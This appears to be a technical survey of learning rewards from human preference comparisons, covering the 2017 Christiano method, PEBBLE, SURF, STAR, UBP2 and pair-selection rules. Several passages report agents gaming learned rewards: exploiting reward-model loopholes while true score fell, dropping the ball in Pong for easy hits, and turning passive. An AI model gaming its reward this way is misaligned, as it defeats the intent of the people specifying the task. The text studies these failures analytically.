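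The changing reward could still leave TRPO exploring too little. TRPO limits each update, which normally keeps the policy exploring for long enough, but the reward may change after the policy has settled on one behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. They left every other setting at values known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

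Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because these had worked on similar problems, and did not report testing off-policy learning. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues showed that off-policy learning was feasible. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from a store of past steps, and recomputed the reward of each stored step whenever the algorithm drew it for training. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue that using an on-policy algorithm had also increased the amount of feedback people had to give, because an agent that learns slowly from its experience needs more feedback during training.

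### Removing clues about the task

A benchmark environment can reveal what the task is even when the agent can't see the reward. The standard versions of the robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, so an agent that receives a positive reward on most steps can earn more by staying upright, even if no comparison has taught it that falling is bad.

Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent could learn about only through comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over. The scripted teacher treated the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen, along with BeamRider's count of enemy ships and Enduro's speedometer. For the robots, they dropped the usual penalty for large torques,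 which people cannot see in a video.

These changes make the test stricter, but they also alter the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues removed episode endings in the same way and found that their agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, never learned to surface for air. The penalty for the end of the game was small, and staying down gave the agent extra time to shoot enemies.

### Eight simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk. For each task, the researchers trained some agents on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm made the human comparisons for six tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two because time was short. As a baseline, the researchers trained agents on the true reward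 with the same kind of algorithm.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Human labels ranged from half as effective as scripted labels to equally effective, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where they were more effective. Training on the learned reward was less stable than training on the true reward, but average performance was similar.

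Each human result is a single run, while the other curves average five. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when it starts from different random numbers, so a small gap between people and the scripted teacher in any one task means little. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with repeated training. It trained agents from seven fixed datasets of robot behaviour, with five runs for each, and the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The gap was larger in one of the walking datasets, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

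With 1,400 scripted labels, the 2017 agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the scripted labels were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. If a robot usually leans forward just before it gains speed, leaning will appear in many of the preferred clips, and the reward model will start to reward it. The agent is then rewarded earlier than it would be under the true reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus may also explain the difference. They did not separate these explanations, so the result is weak evidence that a learned reward is better than the true one.

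The goals in these tasks were also simple. Christiano and colleagues note that each true reward was at most a quadratic function of the robot's observations, and that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. A more complicated goal might need more than 700 comparisons. Lee and colleagues re-implemented the method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and tried it on three other simulated walking and running tasks. Even with up to 2,100 scripted labels, their version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

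### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents had to learn from screen images. Contractors played each game for five minutes and then made 5,500 comparisons. The curve for human feedback again shows a single run, while each of the other curves averages three runs.

In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted labels eventually came close but learned more slowly, so they needed more interaction with the game. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never caught up.

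In most games, human labels were about as good as scripted ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People make mistakes, and contractors who label the same run may disagree. Contractors also work in bursts, so many of their labels may cover one narrow stage of the agent's play.

The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player has to change the colour of every block in a pyramid. With scripted labels, the agent had done nearly as well as with the true reward, so the algorithm was capable of learning the game. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were harsher about the Atari results and wrote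 that the system failed to work at all in games such as Qbert and Breakout.

### When human labels beat the true reward

In Enduro, a driving game, the goal is to overtake other cars. An A2C agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and rarely overtakes anyone, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. The scripted teacher has the same problem, because it rates two clips as tied when neither earns any points.

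The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. For example, they could prefer a clip of a car closing in on the one ahead to a clip of a car crawling along, even though neither had overtaken another car. Their labels acted as reward shaping, and the agent outperformed A2C trained on the true reward.

The advantage of human labels in Enduro depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues note that the agent trained on human labels did about as well as DQN trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues later trained DQN on scripted labels, and it scored about 1,600. They list A2C's score with scripted labels as 0, and an expert game tester averaged 641. So human judgement made up for A2C's poor exploration, but DQN could score well without it.

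Human labels also clearly beat scripted labels for the ant robot. Christiano and colleagues had told the contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright. If it was upright in both clips or in neither, they were to choose the clip in which it moved faster to the right. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful.

Much of the shaping came from the researchers, who already knew that an upright posture would help the robot learn to walk and said so in the instructions. This was easier than putting it in a formula, because "posture first, then speed" doesn't require deciding how many points each is worth. But the result doesn't show that people without such instructions would have discovered a better reward.

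OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), attributes such successes to people sometimes shaping the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward function. Ibarz and colleagues found that shaping more often did harm than good. They trained agents on nine Atari games with a mixture of expert demonstrations and comparisons. Human labels beat scripted ones only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge.

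In Pong and Breakout the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and as a result it got stuck repeating movements that made no progress.

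Human shaping therefore has the same weakness as hand-written intermediate rewards. Catching up with a car leads to passing it, but a person comparing two-second clips cannot easily tell whether other promising behaviour will lead to further progress.

Combining many people's judgements may help. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings in which 50 people continuously rated an agent as it learned. They turned each person's ratings into comparisons, but only between moments within the same five-second window, because people's standards shifted over a session. Ten ratings in a window gave 45 pairs, and ratings that differed by less than 5% of the scale counted as ties. They then fitted one reward model per person and judged every pair by a vote across the 50 models.

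In both games that had an expert-written reward, agents trained on the combined votes outperformed agents trained on that reward. The expert reward was based on distances and on how much of the map the agent had explored, so outperforming it is a harder test than outperforming Enduro's rare points. But each person spent ten minutes on each of these games, more than eight hours per game in total, and during the first part of training the agents also received the game's own reward for success. When each agent relied on one person's comparisons and all 50 people took part, the method did slightly worse in one of the games than simply predicting the ratings.

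### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also tested having the scripted teacher give all its labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early clips are the likely cause. An untrained Pong agent misses almost every ball, so the clips include many lost points and hardly any won ones. The reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad. Once the agent can return every shot, no labelled clip shows similar play, and the predicted rewards are guesses. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can overestimate the reward in such situations, which encourages the agent to stay in them.

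Ibarz and colleagues ran a related experiment with reward models from the end of successful runs. These models had learned from thousands of labels collected throughout training. They froze each model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than an agent trained alongside its reward model, even though its reward was good from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while its true score fell.

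The new agent explored differently and reached behaviour that the old labels did not cover. This affects label efficiency because the few thousand comparisons that train one agent may not specify the task for the next, which may need fresh labels.

### Where "less than 1%" comes from

The claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions follows from the settings for Atari. Each of the 5,500 comparisons showed two clips of 25 steps, and a run lasted 50 million steps:

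$$\frac{5{,}500\times 2\times 25}{50{,}000{,}000}=\frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000}=0.55\%$$

The true share may be a little lower if some clips overlapped. The same calculation gives 0.68% for the 6,800 labels that Ibarz and colleagues used. For a simulated robot that learned to do backflips, OpenAI reports about 900 comparisons and 70 hours of experience. With two 1.5-second clips per comparison, people saw 45 minutes of video, or about 1.1% of the total. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1% for the method in general, well below any of these figures.

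Christiano and colleagues also say that the method reduces "interaction complexity" by a factor of roughly 1,000. They don't show the calculation, and the factor depends on whether human input is counted in steps seen or comparisons made. The agent took about 180 steps for every step a person saw, but about 9,000 for every comparison a person made.

Like the 1% figure, this factor is relative to having a person judge everything the agent does. Watching 50 million steps of Atari at 15 steps a second would take more than 900 hours, while 5,500 comparisons took about five hours of work.

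The preference-trained agents needed as many environment steps as agents trained on the true reward, and more in Seaquest and Qbert, so neither figure is a saving over ordinary training. The percentage is also low partly because the agents learned slowly. The same 5,500 comparisons would cover 5.5% of a run that lasted only 5 million steps.

Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would also hide the true reward on 99% of the steps. They say that ordinary training would then perform very poorly, though they give no results. This comparison is a little unfair too, because only the preference-trained agent would have a reward model to fill in the missing rewards. It would be fairer to fit a reward model to the true rewards of the same clips, as Christiano and colleagues did in their test of numerical scores.

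### The cost of labels and computing

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card for about $700 a month, and training took about a day. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage.

They concluded from this that reducing the labels further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the labels would save $18 out of $61, and removing them would save $36. The estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting contractors and checking their work, and assumes that labelling needs no special skill. It also applies to a simulator, where experience is cheap. For a physical robot, the 50 million steps would cost far more than the labels.

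Lee and colleagues later described human feedback as very expensive and tried to reduce both the amount of feedback and the number of environment steps needed for training. With an off-policy algorithm and 1,400 scripted labels, their agents performed as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward in the three walking and running tasks where the re-implemented 2017 method had fallen short.

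Changing the algorithm did not help in every case. Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN scores with those from 2017. Both sets of scores come from training with scripted labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

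DQN did much better in Breakout and Enduro and much worse in BeamRider and Qbert, despite having more labels. The two sets of experiments also differed in how they chose clips and trained the reward model, so the table does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Still, it shows that the number of labels needed for a given score depends partly on the reinforcement learning algorithm, not only on how hard the goal is to convey.

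A few hundred human labels can still be too few for a newer method. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the method of Lee and colleagues struggled to train a simulated robot arm to open a window using 400 comparisons from five volunteers. Agents learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers started from a rough hand-written reward and used the comparisons to correct it. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their choices were not fully independent of the benchmark's own reward.

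## Reducing labels by reusing experience and other data

The 2017 algorithm wastes environment steps because it uses each batch of experience only once. Its first questions also waste human judgements on comparing clips of random movement. Later researchers kept the preference cycle but looked for data that could replace some of the labels, starting with the agent's own past experience.

### Exploring before the first label

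PEBBLE, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts without a teacher. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent trains on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log \lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the agent's memory. If the table-cleaning robot holds its arm roughly where it has held it many times before, the distance between the two states might be 0.1, which gives a reward of −2.3. If the robot stretches across the table into a less familiar posture, the distance might be 2, which gives a reward of +0.7. The average reward over all stored states estimates the entropy of the agent's experience, a measure of how widely its states are spread.

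The robot learns nothing about cleaning in this phase, but exploring makes the first clips easier for a person to compare. Two clips of random twitching are hard to tell apart, and choosing between them provides little information about the task. After exploration, one clip may show the robot reaching for the sponge and the other folding up its arm, so the person can judge which is better.

### Relabelling the agent's memory

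PEBBLE then alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. In the walking and running tests, it collected labels every 20,000 steps, or about once every 20 episodes. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, it collected 140 at a time for two of the robots and 70 at a time for the third. It trained three reward models on these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC stores each step as a record of the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward and the next state $s'$. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward that follows an action, by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

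$$y=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of $Q$, and the term with α is an entropy bonus. SAC then makes actions with a high $Q$ more likely. The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy, so SAC can learn from steps that a much older policy took. The record of what happened in the environment is still accurate, however old it is.

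When the reward model changes, only the reward in each stored step goes out of date, so PEBBLE recomputes it for every step. For example, new comparisons might lower the predicted reward for pushing a plate towards the edge from 0.8 to −0.5. If the estimated value of the next state is 2.0 and γ is 0.99, relabelling a stored push lowers its value target from 2.78 to 1.48 without any new experience.

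PEBBLE also relabels the steps from the exploration phase, so the agent can use them to learn the task.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, all simulated. They repeated each experiment ten times with a scripted teacher, and gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 labels.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The older method, re-implemented with PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 labels. This is a fair way to compare label efficiency because it measures each method against its own reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward, and so does not favor PEBBLE merely for using a better algorithm.

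The second set of tests used six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects. The arm had to open a window, open a door, open a drawer, close a drawer, press a button and sweep an object into a hole. PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward in every task and outperformed the older method.

These results needed far more labels than the walking tests. Four of the tasks used between 2,500 and 10,000 comparisons, while opening the drawer used 25,000 and sweeping used 50,000. At the three to five seconds that people took per comparison in 2017, 50,000 comparisons would take between 42 and 69 hours. A script can answer that many questions, but few people would. Lee and colleagues taught agents some other behaviours by answering 50 to 200 comparisons themselves, but those behaviours have no benchmark score.

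### Which change saves what

PEBBLE saves both environment steps and labels, for partly different reasons.

The saving in environment steps comes largely from SAC, which learns from each stored step many times. SAC also has this advantage over PPO with an ordinary reward, so the advantage does not depend on human preferences. Relabelling the stored steps lets the agent keep this advantage while its reward changes.

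The saving in labels comes partly from asking better early questions. When Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to the older method, its performance improved on the walker and the four-legged robot without extra labels. An ablation on the four-legged robot, with 1,400 labels in every run, also supports this. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final score.

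The relabelling result also gives some support to Lee and colleagues' argument that off-policy learning itself saves labels, since the same 1,400 answers produced a better agent when the software applied them to all past experience. But the ablation compares SAC with up-to-date rewards to SAC with stale ones, not SAC to PPO under otherwise equal conditions. The closest test to that added exploration to the older method, which still differed from PEBBLE in how it chose pairs to label. The experiments therefore show that PEBBLE as a whole needs fewer labels, but not how much of the saving is due to off-policy learning.

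### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

An agent's memory also contains a huge number of pairs of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses these pairs to train the reward model, with a technique from semi-supervised learning. The current reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer. If its confidence is above a threshold, SURF treats the prediction, called a pseudo-label, as a human answer. Otherwise it ignores the pair.

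Suppose the model gives clip A a 97% chance of being preferred and the threshold is 95%. The pseudo-label is 1, so the derivative of the loss is 0.97 − 1, or −0.03. This is small, but a thousand such pairs together contribute about as much gradient as 60 human answers to pairs the model rates at 50%. The pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the person wants, so if the model is confidently wrong, they strengthen the mistake. The threshold is there because of this risk.

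The other part of SURF is data augmentation, which means making altered copies of labelled examples. SURF crops a shorter run of consecutive steps from each clip and keeps the person's original answer. A 50-step clip contains eleven different 40-step crops, so one comparison can yield 121 pairs of crops. These are much less informative than 121 separate judgements, and some will have the wrong label. For example, if the person preferred clip A because the robot picked up the sponge in the last five steps, a crop without those steps is still labelled as preferred, even though it leaves out the reason for the preference.

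### Limiting confidence when labels are few

In *STAR* (2025), Bai, Zhao and colleagues start from the opposite concern that a reward model fitted to a hundred comparisons is already too confident. With a label of 1, the usual loss always falls as the gap between the two clips' total predicted rewards grows, so training keeps increasing the gap. The 2017 allowance for random answers weakens this effect but never reverses it.

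STAR replaces the label 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and the label 0 with $\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

$$\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.05, the best gap is 2.9, and training reduces any larger gap. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with fewer labels did better with a larger ε, but that too large a value distorted the reward.

The second part of STAR deals with the policy. An off-policy algorithm estimates the value of actions the agent has never tried, and some of these estimates will be too high by chance. The policy then favours exactly those actions. STAR trains a second, more cautious value function, which in its simplest form is

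$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\ \text{tried in}\ s'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers only actions in the agent's memory, so an untried action cannot raise the estimate. STAR then adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to actions with high $\hat Q$ values. In the cheetah task, STAR overestimated values by 7% and SURF by 32%.

Bai and colleagues tested four methods on three walking and running tasks and three robot arm tasks, with five runs each. A scripted teacher gave 100 labels for running, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for the walker, 1,000 for the four-legged robot and 4,000 for sweeping. The scores below are fractions of what SAC achieved with the true reward. Meta-Reward-Net, the strongest earlier method in the test, adjusts the reward model based on how well the value function trained on it performs.

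| Method | Walking and running | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than Meta-Reward-Net's with the same labels. Both parts of the method contributed. With 100 labels, its agents opened the window in 65% of attempts, compared with 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the penalty on the policy, and 10% without either. The 65% also shows that a score near 1.00 means the agents did about as well as SAC in these runs, not that they solved the task.

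SURF extends PEBBLE but did worse than it here, possibly because a reward model trained on 100 labels gives too many confident but wrong pseudo-labels. Researchers with a rival method ran the test and used the same settings for all four methods, so it doesn't show whether SURF helps with larger label budgets or more careful tuning.

Bai and colleagues also claim a 29.7% improvement over the best existing methods when the agent learns from fixed datasets, but their detailed results don't support that figure. They used the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. STAR averaged 58.7 in the maze tasks and 91.5 in walking and hopping, about 5% and 3% higher than DTR, the best alternative in both groups, which averaged 55.9 and 88.7. In the robot arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0 and IPL averaged 79.3. So the large gain comes from scripted labels,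 and with human labels STAR performs about as well as the best alternatives.

### Related tasks and demonstrations

A reward model may also need fewer labels if it has already learned similar tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) describes training a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks before collecting any for a new one. The method uses meta-learning to find starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. For example, a model that has learned to reward wiping windows and scrubbing worktops should need only a few comparisons to learn about wiping tables. Hejna and Sadigh report that this reduced the feedback needed for new Meta-World tasks by a factor of 20.

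That figure counts only the labels for the new task. In a benchmark, the earlier tasks come with reward functions, so a script can label them. Suppose instead that people have to make 2,000 comparisons for each of ten earlier tasks, and that pre-training then reduces the comparisons needed for a new task from 2,000 to 100. Each new task saves 1,900 comparisons, so it takes eleven new tasks to make up for the initial 20,000. Pre-training therefore makes most sense for a company that trains many similar robots, or for anyone who already has the earlier labels.

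Demonstrations are another source of information. In their 2018 work on nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate recordings of expert play, which stayed in its memory during later training. They also generated comparisons without human labelers by pairing a clip from a demonstration with a clip from the agent and marking the demonstration as better.

With a scripted teacher answering the other comparisons, the combination outperformed imitation alone in seven of the nine games and human players in two. Because the baseline was imitation alone, the seven wins show that comparisons improve on demonstrations, but not how many comparisons the demonstrations saved. The saving is likely to be largest in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a random agent almost never scores, so its early clips give a teacher little to compare.

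Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, a requirement that preferences were meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues gave this as a reason for starting PEBBLE with exploration. The automatic comparisons also become misleading if the agent gets better than the demonstrator, because they still favour the demonstration.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no demonstrations, earlier tasks or stored experience. Its agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to simulate the outcomes of actions.

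At each step, the agent generates 512 possible sequences of actions, seven or eleven steps long, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the best 64, generates similar sequences, and repeats this six times. Then it takes the first action of the resulting plan and starts again from the new state. The score of a plan of length $H$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

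where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\hat q_H$ is the estimated value of everything after the plan ends. The method keeps several copies of the reward model, the dynamics model and the value function. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ measure how uncertain the copies leave each prediction, and the λ weights set how much uncertainty counts in a plan's favour. The table-cleaning robot might therefore try a corner of the table where its models disagree about what would happen or whether a person would like it. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

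Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher, using between 500 labels for closing a door and 10,000 for hammering a nail. They report the success rate averaged over a million environment steps of training, so a method that succeeds early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net and 60.8% for RUNE, which rewards exploration where the reward models disagree. All the methods had the same label limit in each task, so UBP2's gain is mainly in interaction efficiency.

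Planning with a world model accounts for little of UBP2's gain over Meta-Reward-Net. A version of UBP2 that planned ahead but ignored uncertainty averaged 62.6%, only one point more than Meta-Reward-Net. The other 13.5 points came from the uncertainty terms and a different way of choosing pairs to label. In ablations with five runs per task, removing the term for uncertainty about the dynamics lowered the average to 69.8%, while removing the term for uncertainty about the reward lowered it only to 75.5%. Most of the benefit of exploring what is uncertain in these tasks seems to come from learning how objects move, which an agent has to learn regardless of what the person wants.

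The gain also varied by task. UBP2 opened a drawer in 77.7% of attempts, about twice the rate of Meta-Reward-Net, but succeeded at hammering in only 29.9%. When the agents learned from camera images, a method without a world model did better than UBP2 on the cheetah task.

### Learning a representation before knowing the task

A company may already have a large collection of recorded robot behaviour with no rewards attached. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use such a collection to learn what the robot can do before anyone specifies the task. Their method relies on separating where a policy leads from how good those places are:

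$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

Here $M(s,a,s')$ is how often the robot will visit state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. For a given policy, $M$ depends only on the environment, so an algorithm can learn it without rewards.

Pre-training represents $M$ as a product of two networks, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$. The network $B$ describes each state with a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers. The vector $z$ has the same length and represents a task, and $F$ describes where the policy for that task leads. If the reward is known, an average gives the matching $z$, and the value of each action is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The robot can then switch from wiping tables to stacking plates by changing $z$, without training a new policy.

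Preferences can also determine $z$. If $\bar B(A)$ is the average of $B$ over the states in clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to C is

$$\hat P(A\succ C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z^\top\left(\bar B(A)-\bar B(C)\right)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again. Fitting it is much easier than training a whole network on the same comparisons, because only a few hundred numbers have to be found and the problem has no misleading local optima. Yang and colleagues say that their method needs no reward model, but $z^\top B(s)$ serves the same purpose as the weighted sums of features in the 2011 and 2012 work. The features now come from a neural network. In a second stage, the method fine-tunes $F$ and $B$ together with $z$.

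Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks, with 2,000 scripted labels and five runs per task. The recordings came from agents that had explored without a goal. The table compares the method's average return in each group of four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000, with that of the best of five earlier methods for fixed datasets.

| Tasks | Best earlier method | Fitting $z$ only | With fine-tuning |
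|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a goal | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Yang and colleagues report an average score of 344.7 for the cheetah tasks, but the four scores they list average 424.

In the four-legged robot tasks, reducing the number of labeled comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the method's score by only about 10%. But the recordings limit what labels can achieve. In one of the point tasks, the goal was in the bottom right corner, which the exploring agents had rarely visited, and the fine-tuned method scored 6. More comparisons of the same recordings could not have shown the agent how to get there.

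With human labels the advantage is smaller, as it was for STAR. Yang and colleagues compared their method with DPPO and LiRE, using three existing collections of human comparisons. In two of the collections a simulated hand turns a pen, and their method scored 70.2 against DPPO's 76.3 in one and 89.0 against 75.1 in the other. In the third, a robot arm presses a button, and their method succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 70.0% for LiRE. The scores varied by about ten points between runs, so only the second pen result suggests a real improvement.

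## Choosing which pairs to show the human

A run that produces 1,000 clips yields 499,500 possible pairs. A person with time for 700 comparisons will see about one in 700 of them, so the software needs a rule for choosing. It can choose at random, but some answers improve the reward model far more than others. Methods for choosing the examples most worth labelling are called active learning.

### Three pairs and three reward models

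Suppose the table-cleaning robot has three reward models, as in the 2017 method, and the software is selecting from three pairs of clips. In the first pair, the robot wipes up a stain in one clip and knocks a plate off the table in the other. The second pair shows two nearly identical wipes. In the third, the robot wipes around the plates in one clip and stacks them before wiping in the other, and no earlier comparison has involved stacking.

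The table gives each model's probability that the person will prefer the first clip. The last three columns are scores from three selection rules.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Disagreement | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain or broken plate | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Two similar wipes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wiping around or stacking | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

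The answer to the first pair is almost certain in advance, so it would barely change the models' probabilities. Both answers to the second pair are equally likely under all three models, so neither can favour one model over another. The models give different probabilities for the answer to the third pair, so that answer helps to distinguish them. If the models start out equally plausible and the person prefers wiping around the plates, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model 1 from 33% to 58% and lowers that of model 3 to 6%. If the person prefers stacking, model 3 rises to 67% and model 1 falls to 4%.

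Random choice ignores the predictions and gives every pair the same chance.

Ensemble disagreement, the variance of the models' predictions, selects the third pair. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, drawing ten candidate pairs for every one they showed to a person and keeping those with the highest variance.

The entropy rule averages the predictions into one probability $\bar p$ and measures how uncertain that leaves the answer:

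$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

Entropy peaks at one bit when $\bar p$ is 50%. This rule narrowly picks the two similar wipes, though the human's answer about them wouldn't help determine which model is right.

Expected information gain corrects this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the software knew which of the $M$ models was right:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

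For the third pair this is 0.993 − 0.575, or about 0.42 bits. For the similar wipes it is 1 − 1, or zero. Choosing at random among the three pairs would yield 0.14 bits on average.

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' predictions, and information gain often pick the same pair, but they can differ when the models are nearly certain. Suppose three models predict the probability that the person will prefer the first option in a pair. Predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a higher variance than predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7 (0.027 against 0.019), but the second set has almost twice the information gain (0.14 bits against 0.08). If the person made the unlikely choice in the second case, it would be evidence for the third model, which gave that choice thirty times the probability that the other two did.

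All these scores are only as reliable as the reward models used to compute them. Three networks may agree about a pair because earlier comparisons show which behaviour the human prefers, or because no comparison has covered the behaviour and the networks happen to generalise in the same way. Disagreement and information gain are low in both cases.

### Why moderate differences teach most

Even with a single reward model, some pairs are more useful than others. Suppose the reward is one feature multiplied by an unknown weight, and the two clips' totals for that feature differ by $d$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical information that an answer carries about the weight is

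$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first clip. If the weight is 1, identical clips ($d=0$) give no information. A difference of 1 gives 0.20, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a difference of 5 gives only 0.17, because the answer is then almost certain. The best pair is one where the person will choose the better clip about 92% of the time.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends choosing pairs that differ moderately in reward and together cover a broad range of possible answers or behaviours. For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* includes rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

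### The value of an answer

The purpose of asking is to get a better agent, and a more accurate reward model is only a means to that. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the expected value of information as the ideal rule. It is the improvement in the agent that an answer would bring, averaged over the possible answers $y$:

$$\text{EVOI}=\sum_y P(y)\,J(\pi_y)-J(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent would follow without the answer, $\pi_y$ is the policy it would learn after answer $y$, and $J$ is the expected return. Since the true reward is unknown, $J$ must average over the reward functions that are still plausible.

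An answer can provide a lot of information about the reward but do little to improve the robot's behaviour. The table-cleaning robot's reward models may differ on whether a broken glass is worse than a broken plate. If the robot no longer breaks either, the answer would improve the models without changing its behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier methods, arguing that many different reward functions rank behaviour in the same way, so questions that only distinguish between those functions bring little benefit. It proposes learning the reward only as precisely as the behaviour requires, for example until the ranking of trajectories is clear.

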